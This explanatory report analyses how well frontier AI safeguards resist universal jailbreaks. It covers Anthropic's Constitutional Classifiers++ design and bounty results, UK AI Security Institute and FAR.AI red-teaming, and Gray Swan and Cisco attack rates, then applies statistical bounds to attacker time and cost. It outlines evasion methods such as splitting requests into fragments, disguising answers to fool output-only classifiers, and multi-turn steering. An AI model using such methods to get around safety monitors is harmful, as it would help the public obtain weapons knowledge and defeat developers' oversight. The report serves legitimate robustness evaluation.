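The most informative experiment in the report measured how much a jailbreak helped the person using it. Twenty-four people with science or engineering backgrounds, but no experience in biology, had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model with its safeguards turned off, and eight had a model with safeguards on and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak whenever the model refused.

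Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the jailbreak did not do significantly better than the group with internet search, while the group with the safeguards-off model did significantly better than both. This jailbreak apparently got past the safeguards but removed most of the model's usefulness. With groups of only eight, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The jailbreak group also had technical trouble and got an extra day to make up for it. Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce a model's usefulness as much.

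From this, Anthropic concluded that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It based this forecast on judgement, not calculation. The claim is much more modest than "no universal jailbreak", and perhaps more useful, because Anthropic accepts that safeguards will sometimes fail and makes the speed of repair part of its case for release.

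### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, after testers found two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments and have the model put them together. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer.

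These attacks reduce the model's performance by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers inferred that attackers could probably find techniques that reduce performance even less, which weakens any argument that jailbreaks are safe because they produce bad answers.

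The first fix was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request, making disguised content easier to recognise. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the larger one. It can flag exchanges on weaker evidence because flagging them doesn't block them.

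In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. As the model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by weights it has learned and adds them up to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

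final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system blocks the answer if the final score is above a threshold. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. The scores of two separate classifiers are more closely correlated, so an attack that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage is a topic filter that checks whether content is related to biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. Judging only from the design, a topic filter seems likely to send more ordinary biology on for a closer look and to have more trouble with requests that hide their subject. Anthropic's robustness results can't be assumed to hold for OpenAI's filters.

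Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by how often testers found a "high-risk vulnerability", which they define as an attack that answers more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the safeguards-off detail:

- Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the earlier design, or one for every 53,000.
- They found two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or one for every 113,000.
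- For the version with two separate classifiers in sequence, they found five in 569,000, or one for every 114,000.
- For the final version they found one in 198,000 queries, over an estimated 1,736 hours.

The overall trend is one of improvement, though the figure for the final version depends on a single successful attack. That attack took 30 hours to find, slightly less than the 33-hour average for the previous version, so the final version did not improve on this measure.

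Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading checklists, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. The systems also guarded different models. Most of these changes should have helped testers find universal jailbreaks, so they probably don't explain the improvement, but they make the size of the improvement hard to measure.

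Whether the final version has a universal jailbreak depends on which of the paper's standards one uses. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as strategies that get past the safeguards on a majority of the target queries. In the results, they report that no universal jailbreak answered all eight questions at half detail. The one high-risk attack answered six or seven, so it seems to meet the first standard but fails the second.

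Another footnote qualifies the result for the version with two separate classifiers. In the bounty programme, which had a top reward of $35,000, no single jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as the safeguards-off model. Expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper has no comparable expert result for the final version, although the authors thank the UK and US government institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking "various versions" of the system.

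In its summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was for the 2025 system that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers rebuilt the earlier design for the new comparison, and that version refused 0.073% of production traffic. Against that version the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is more impressive, since the new system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% before.

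### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards in over 1,000 hours of testing. The launch post gives no such figure for biology, where Anthropic relied on a much broader filter that sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had widened the filter because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. A broad filter leaves less room for borderline requests, but it doesn't show how well the system would recognise disguised requests.

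The definition of "universal" had changed again, to any prompt, script or harness (software that runs a model through a task) that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. This suits cyberattacks, in which a model has to carry out a long series of actions and isolated answers are of little use. But the definition doesn't specify a number of tasks or a level of performance, so two testers could disagree about whether the same attack qualifies.

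Outside organisations also failed to find a universal jailbreak on long tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window. This progress is probably the most important finding in the launch post, because a team that gets partway in a short time may well get further with more time. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

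One of Anthropic's partners tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none, even when the partner combined a request with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This mainly shows that copying a public jailbreak didn't work at launch.

In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The card's section on robustness testing is also in the cybersecurity chapter. A few days later, after the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model, Quartz (2026) reported a stronger claim from the company, that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the models without finding a universal jailbreak. The larger total of hours may be correct,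 since it covers more testers than the bounty did, but this claim leaves out the institute's partial success.

Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement does not rule out jailbreaks, including universal ones, that the company would grade below critical. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

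The table lists Anthropic's human red-team tests and the standard it applied in each. "Half detail" means a score at least half that of the model with safeguards off.

| System under test | Reported effort | What counted as universal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bounty programme (results published early 2025) | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | One technique, detailed answers to all 10 questions | None. Nine reports answered at least 7 at half detail |
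| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One technique, detailed answers to all 8 questions | One, and one borderline. Two more people answered all 8 by other means |
| Earlier design, in the 2026 comparison | 695,000 queries | All 8 questions at half detail | Four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | All 8 questions at half detail | One, after 100 hours |
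| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 569,000 queries | All 8 questions, in detail similar to the safeguards-off model | None in the bounty programme. Outside it, experts found some |
| Final Constitutional Classifiers++ | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | All 8 questions at half detail | None. One attack answered 6 or 7 |
| Claude Fable 5, cybersecurity safeguards | Over 1,000 hours in the bounty programme | Using the model as if it had no safeguards | None. The UK institute made progress towards one |

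## What have outside testers found?

Outside testers have found universal jailbreaks in most of the leading models they have attacked, including some whose developers had invested heavily in safeguards. This took them from ten minutes to most of a working day, depending on the model and the request. The published evidence comes mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI, and two companies that sell AI security, Gray Swan and Cisco.

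### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The institute calls an attack universal if it works "across a range of malicious requests", but gives no percentage. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The UK government pays for the tests, which the institute runs in partnership with the developers.

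The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart, which it attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the later one required a new jailbreak and took over 7 hours, about forty times as long. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) said he would have been very happy to hear of such a change six months earlier.

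The institute doesn't say whether one company made both systems, so some of the increase may reflect a difference between companies. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", since it depends on who is attacking and how soon they find the right idea. But his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved, which makes the 7 hours more impressive. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

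Attack times also vary widely between models of about the same age. Davies says his team took about 30 minutes to break some of the latest models and about 5 hours to break others. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards, meaning those against biological misuse, even if people on social media break the model for other purposes within a day.

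The institute attributes these differences to how much each company invests in safeguards. With Gray Swan, it compared models' scores on a set of graduate-level science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if it can process a language that the smaller model monitoring it cannot.

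The claim about "every system" covers models released up to October 2025, and the public record since then is less complete. Anthropic says the institute got only part of the way to a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in a brief testing window. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

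GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026, with Sol as the most capable of its three models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model looks for vulnerabilities and develops exploits on its own, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks it received. The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

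The failure is easy to believe because OpenAI is reporting on its own safeguards. But the company doesn't say how many jailbreaks the institute found or how many requests each one had to unlock, and it reports no biology results from the institute.

OpenAI also gave the institute information that a real attacker wouldn't have: the exact wording of the rules, the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Four private red-teaming organisations, presumably paid by OpenAI, had similar access for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

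OpenAI also used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate fell to 10.0%, and to 0% after further fixes. OpenAI gives no such percentages for the institute's jailbreaks, but a few experts with inside information seem to have achieved more in hours than this search did.

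### What an attacker can do with public techniques

Few attackers have the institute's skill or access. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) measured how well hosted models resist techniques that are mostly available to anyone. They thank two firms for helping to check the test questions but name no funder.

FAR.AI has worked with some of the companies it ranks. According to its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and helped OpenAI and Anthropic address them. Those two companies ranked highest on the leaderboard, perhaps because the fixes worked, or perhaps because both have had more practice against FAR.AI's kind of attack.

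The researchers collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

They then assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical details without stating a purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half state the harmful purpose.

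Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the surviving attacks on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them, which is 54 requests.

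An attack counted as successful if three automated graders agreed that the answer complied with the request, was relevant to it, and contained enough of the expected harmful content. The graders did not check whether the content was correct.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
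| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The totals, 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, count attacks that passed in at least one domain. Many of these are variations on the same idea, so Grok 4.5 has fewer than 448 separate weaknesses. The success rates are more informative. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in some domain, compared with 6% of the random ones.

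The expert mostly exploited weak points that random search had already exposed. Someone with the software but no particular skill could therefore find them too, though more slowly. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The $58 and $278 are what the researchers spent divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyber on Grok 4.5. The technical report also has a more careful estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. By that estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the domains where random search found any. All these figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.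 An attacker who had to build it would pay far more, though the models would probably rank the same.

### The result for biology

Biology was the exception, as random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. The expert's attacks had produced ten for biology on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, so none of Grok 4.5's 448 universal jailbreaks covers biology. The launch announcement suggests otherwise, saying that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested".

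This is probably because all four companies filter biology requests. Timm and colleagues also sent their requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often each company's system rejected them before the model began to answer. Each company blocked at least 80% of the biology requests this way. Anthropic blocked all of the cyber requests and OpenAI blocked between 80% and 95%, while Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blocked none.

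This kind of filter can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's system rejected under 3% of the chemical requests at that stage, yet nobody found a universal jailbreak for chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's own refusals, or checks that run while it answers, presumably stopped those attacks.

Grading errors also make the biology result less reassuring. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand and compared their labels with the automated verdicts. The automated graders counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

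The one-third figure comes from only 60 responses, and the graders probably miss more for some attacks than for others. The ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that an attack could pass. Still, the leaderboard probably undercounts biology jailbreaks, the kind most developers worry about most.

The leaderboard doesn't report false positives either. Anthropic's system rejected all 360 harmful requests before Fable 5 could answer, but the test doesn't measure how much legitimate work the system would also have rejected.

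### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that users can't reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons through any known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

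Timm and colleagues admit it is hard to say how robust a model should be, because that depends on who might attack it and what they could do with the answers. They think a minimum is easier to set, because several developers already use defences that stop these attacks and have publicly described those defences. A company that doesn't match them can hardly claim the problem is unsolved. The researchers recommend separate filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. They also want developers to test combinations of attack techniques, since a model that resists each one alone may still fail against several together.

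FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. This would work well for ruling out the weakest products, because a failure is hard to excuse. A pass means much less, and FAR.AI says it is "not a certificate of safety". The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's behaviour, because each one needs a long and expensive search, but the researchers say these attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models. A developer could also pass by training its filters on the 67 techniques, without becoming much better at stopping other attacks.

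### How often a single attempt succeeds

Gray Swan measures something easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt gets harmful help from a model. Its attacks come from the company's public competitions, and it keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It tests new models soon after release, so it covers several that came out after FAR.AI's report:

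| Model (November 2026) | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% |

About one in 34 biology attempts succeeds on GPT-6.2 Astra, and about one in 16 on Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because 3% of attempts can succeed even if nobody has a technique that works on three quarters of requests.

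Gray Swan's latest competition ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% averages their results with those of the many participants who never succeeded, so it probably understates what a skilled attacker can do. Gray Swan also hides which model is which. This keeps participants from favouring a company, but it also stops them from using knowledge of a particular model's defences, which a real attacker would use.

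Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes over 19 competitions since September 2024. It sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models can be broken. But the attack success rates it publishes are mostly low, and it ranks all the models on the same measure.

Cisco's five-turn tests, which the press reported in July 2026, sound much more alarming. Its researchers succeeded up to 88% of the time in getting information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found no model fully resistant, according to The Next Web, relaying the Wall Street Journal. Cisco sells products that protect companies' AI systems, so it stands to gain if customers believe the built-in safeguards are inadequate. That is a reason to examine its method closely before relying on the figure.

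The 88% figure is the top of a range and doesn't describe all three chatbots. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from the history of a state programme to a laboratory procedure. FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak for biology on Claude Fable 5. Both findings can be right, because Cisco's researchers steered the conversation gradually, whereas FAR.AI sent attacks written in advance. Cisco may also have counted milder answers as successes.

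### Why GPT-5.6 Sol held in one test and fell in another

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, and FAR.AI reported that 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had produced none. Both reports are probably correct, because the tests had little in common.

| | UK institute, as reported by OpenAI | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
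| Domain of the published result | Cyber | Five domains, including cyber and biology |
| Attackers | Specialists with inside information about the safeguards | Software, and one red-teamer who chose 500 combinations |
| Adaptation | Several rounds, with live feedback from the classifiers | None |
| What the model had to do | Included long hacking tasks with many steps | Answer written requests, sometimes with a scripted follow-up |
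| What counted as universal | No threshold published | At least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain |
| When | In rounds before launch, with fixes in between | After launch, in the week of 13 July |

FAR.AI also tested cyber and found nothing there either, so the choice of domain doesn't explain the difference. But the institute's success in cyber doesn't show that it could also have broken the biology safeguards. On earlier models, its experts took much longer to break biology safeguards than those in other domains.

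The institute's ability to adapt its attacks probably explains much more of the difference. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, so it couldn't revise one that the safeguards blocked. The institute's experts could see which part of an attempt had set off a classifier, change it and try again. The results for GPT-5.5 follow the same pattern, since the institute broke it in six hours and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. That makes it less likely that luck explains either tester's result with GPT-5.6 Sol.

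The institute's inside information must also have helped, but the published results don't show how much. A capable criminal group could adapt its attacks but couldn't read the monitor's reasoning. So GPT-5.6 Sol is probably harder for such a group to break than it was for the institute, but easier than FAR.AI's result suggests.

The different success criteria could favor either group's results. OpenAI gives no threshold for the institute's jailbreaks, so some of them might have failed FAR.AI's 75% rule. But a jailbreak used in a long hacking task has to keep working over many steps, which FAR.AI's written requests didn't test. OpenAI had also already worked on fixing the institute's jailbreaks when FAR.AI began, and those fixes may have stopped some of FAR.AI's attacks too.

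Given these differences, FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is a lower bound only on what an attacker would spend running FAR.AI's software until it found a universal jailbreak. A specialist who charged $300 an hour and took ten hours, in line with the times the institute has reported, would cost $3,000. That estimate leaves out the specialist's years of practice and the value of any inside information, but it shows that breaking GPT-5.6 Sol by another method could cost well under $14,000.

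## How much robustness does a test result prove?

If testers attack a system for many hours and nobody finds a universal jailbreak, a reader can calculate a limit on how easy one is to find, though the limit is usually weaker than the number of hours suggests. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, report over 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers++ without a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. To apply this result to an attacker who has 100 hours, a reader has to do some arithmetic and check several assumptions.

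### The bound for zero finds

Assume for now that every hour of testing has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, whoever is working and whatever they have already tried. If testers find λ universal jailbreaks per hour on average, the probability that they find none in H hours is

P(no finds) = e^(−λH)

A high λ would make a long test with no finds very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give this result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λH) = 0.05 gives λH = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the highest rate the test leaves open is

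λ = 3/H

If testers find no universal jailbreak in n hours, the rate of finds could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,700 hours, the rate could be as high as 3/1,700, or one find every 570 hours or so. The test therefore supports the claim that a universal jailbreak takes at least about 570 hours to find on average, a third of the time spent testing.

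Some attackers will succeed sooner than average. At an average rate of one find per 567 hours, a person who spends 100 hours has a 16% chance of success (1 − e^(−100/567)). If twenty people each spend 100 hours working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97% (1 − e^(−2,000/567)).

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, and the test result is compatible with there being no universal jailbreak. A less pessimistic assumption is about one find per 2,450 hours, the rate at which the testers would have had an even chance of finding nothing. At that rate, one attacker with 100 hours would have a 4% chance of succeeding, but there would be a 56% chance that at least one of the twenty attackers succeeds.

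The table gives the 95% bound for tests of different lengths. The last two columns are upper limits.

| Hours of testing with no find | Mean time to discovery is at least | One attacker with 100 hours succeeds | At least one of twenty succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 hours | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 330 hours | 26% | Over 99% |
| 1,700 | 570 hours | 16% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 3,300 hours | 3% | 45% |
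| 117,000 | 39,000 hours | 0.3% | 5% |

Testing provides little evidence about a group of attackers who spend more time in total than the testers did. To show that twenty people with 100 hours each have at most a 5% chance of a find between them, a developer would need about 117,000 hours of testing without a find, or nearly 60 people working full time for a year. Anthropic's bounty programme for its 2025 prototype involved an estimated 4,720 hours of testing.

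### What counts as a find, and as an hour

The bound depends on the number of finds, so changing the definition of a universal jailbreak can change the bound even when the system stays the same. If a universal jailbreak only has to work on a majority of the eight questions, the testers' best attack counts as one find, and the bound rises from 3/H to about 4.7/H. With the exact total of 1,736 hours, the minimum mean time to discovery drops from about 580 hours to 370, and the 100-hour attacker's chance rises to 24%.

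The hours are an estimate too. Cunningham and colleagues derived them from API logs divided into five-minute blocks. They probably counted only blocks in which a participant sent something. If so, the total leaves out time spent thinking or reading, and a real attacker would need more hours than the bound implies.

Attempts are easier to count. The testers made about 198,000, excluding those from users whose requests the classifiers rarely refused, since they may have been using the free access for other work. By the rule of three, the rate of universal jailbreaks could be as high as one per 66,000 attempts. At the testers' pace of about 114 attempts an hour, this matches the bound of one per 580 hours. But a script that sent one request per second would make 66,000 attempts in about 18 hours, if the account stayed open. A bound in hours therefore applies only to attackers who work at roughly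 the testers' speed.

### Whose hours

The calculation so far assumes that all testers are equally skilled, but they are not. Suppose that 100 of the 1,700 hours came from experts who find a universal jailbreak once every 100 hours on average, and the other 1,600 came from people who would never find one. The chance of finding none would then be e^(−1), or 37%. For experts, the test supports only the bound from their own 100 hours, which is a mean of at least 33 hours per universal jailbreak. At that bound, an expert with 100 hours has a 95% chance of finding one.

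Experts found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's previous version, although its bounty programme had found none. Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the hours spent testing the final version by person or skill, so readers can't calculate a separate bound for experts.

A pooled average can be misleading. In Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and four of them won, which is one success per 925 hours. That figure describes hardly any of the participants. The winners took only 50 hours each on average, and most of the others might never have succeeded however long they worked.

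Gray Swan's November 2026 competition also suggests that success depends partly on the attacker's skill. On average, each message had a 2.8% chance of breaking a model. If that chance were the same no matter who wrote the message, a person who sent 200 messages would fail to break anything only about 0.3% of the time, but about three quarters of the participants broke nothing. Many of them probably gave up after a handful of messages, but differences in skill must account for some of the gap.

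Discovery rates also change as people learn. If a universal jailbreak takes one person at least 30 hours of sustained work, 170 testers who spend ten hours each will find nothing in 1,700 hours, while a single attacker who persists for 40 hours may succeed. In the public demonstration, nobody passed every level during the first five days, so a test that ended then would have recorded no complete passes. The rate can also fall as testers run out of ideas, and then the bound overstates the risk from attackers who continue for months.

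Some features of these tests, such as the sample questions and grading checklists that Anthropic provided, help a tester get more done in an hour than an attacker would. This is a good reason to think an ordinary novice would need more than the 570 hours. It's less reassuring about a specialist, whose skill probably helps more than the checklists do.

Finally, attackers talk to each other. At the 95% bound, about three of the twenty attackers would succeed if they all worked alone. If one of them posts the technique online, all twenty can use it, and so can anyone else who reads the post. A jailbreak that spreads widely should also reach the developer, who can usually fix it once informed, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). A jailbreak that a small group shares privately is harder for the developer to fix, because they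 may not find out about it.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Some testers report the chance that a single attempt works instead of the time it takes to find a jailbreak. On Gray Swan's biological weapons test, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 2.9%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.029)^n

This passes 50% at 24 attempts and reaches 95% at 100.

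But attempts aren't independent. Success depends largely on which attack is paired with which request, and repeating the same pair changes only the model's random choice of words. Suppose that one pair in ten works 29% of the time and the rest never work. The average is still 2.9%, but an attacker who picks a pair at random and repeats it 100 times has about a 10% chance of success instead of 95%. Switching to a new attack after each refusal brings the chance closer to the formula's 95%, and an attacker who works out why the last attempt failed can do better than the formula predicts. If the account is closed after the tenth refusal, though, the attacker won't reach 100 attempts.

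The success rate also depends on what testers count as an attempt. In the competition, Gray Swan counts each message from the user. If someone needs five messages to steer a model into a harmful answer, that is one success in five attempts, though another tester might count the whole conversation as one successful attempt.

Even a 95% chance of getting one harmful answer is a long way from a universal jailbreak. An average of 2.9% could come from two very different situations:

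- About three attacks in every hundred work on every request. Several universal jailbreaks then exist, and somebody who tries attacks at random will hit one after about 34 tries.
- Every attack works on about three requests in every hundred. No universal jailbreak exists, and each new question requires a new search.

In the second situation, an attacker who needs ten answers would make about 345 attempts on average, leaving hundreds of refusals in the developer's logs. With a universal jailbreak that works three times in four, the attacker would need about 13 attempts. The average success rate is the same in both situations, so a reader needs each attack's success rate across all the requests to tell them apart.

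### Where "more than $14,200" comes from

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that finding one would cost more than $14,000 ($14,200 in its technical report). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as "no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000", which sounds as though the testers had spent that much without success. If they had, the rule of three would apply to dollars as it does to hours, and the 95% lower bound on the average cost of finding one would be about $4,700.

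In fact the $14,200 already includes the rule of three. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost to an attacker roughly as

price per attempt × attempts needed to check each attack × number of attacks tried before one works

If no attack works, the last factor has no finite estimate, so the calculation uses 3 as the expected number of successes, the largest value compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. The $14,200 figure already includes this correction, so dividing it by three would repeat the correction.

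The technical report overstates the result in another way. It says the researchers are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200. But the calculation bounds only the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker with $1,000 would have about a 7% chance of success, and half of all attackers would succeed before spending $9,900.

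The arithmetic is also hard to reproduce. The report gives the same figure, $14,200, for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gives that figure both for an attacker who first screens attacks cheaply and for one who tests each of them in full. The formula uses each model's own prices, so the results should differ. FAR.AI presumably applied the same ceiling in every case, but the report doesn't explain how it chose that ceiling.

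For models that did break, the dollar figures depend heavily on how the hypothetical attacker is assumed to work. An attacker who first screens each attack on three requests pays a median of $122 on Grok 4.5 and $285 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One who skips the screening pays $925 and $3,300. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

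Applying the rule of three to the attacks themselves may be clearer. None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so up to 3 in 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations could be. At that upper limit, more than 300,000 attacks would work. The 500 attacks that a red-teamer built by hand also failed, which is reassuring, but the rule of three doesn't cover them because the red-teamer didn't choose them at random.

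All of this assumes that the test detects every universal jailbreak tried. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%. This matters most in biology, where FAR.AI's graders missed about a third of the successes.

### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

Cryptographers have long rated a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They point out that two models can both have a 100% attack success rate after ten tries, even if one is broken on the first try and the other only on the tenth.

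The test allows an attack up to ten tries at each harmful request. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests that the model has answered after each number of tries against the average number of computing operations the attack has used so far. The count includes operations by the target model, any second model that helps with the attack, and the model that judges the answers. The main summary figure is the amount of computation at which the attack has worked on half of the requests.

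The researchers tested ten small models whose weights are public. The table compares two attacks: wrapping the request in ready-made templates, which takes little computation, and using the model's internal workings to optimise the prompt, which takes much more. Computation is in trillions of operations per request.

| Model | Templates: computation to reach half | Templates: answered within ten tries | Optimised: computation to reach half | Optimised: answered within ten tries |
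|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |
| Tulu3, after learning from examples | 52.4 | 50% | Never reached | 31% |
| Tulu3, after all training stages | 25.7 | 90% | 503.6 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 86% | Never reached | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 83% | 189.0 | 67% |

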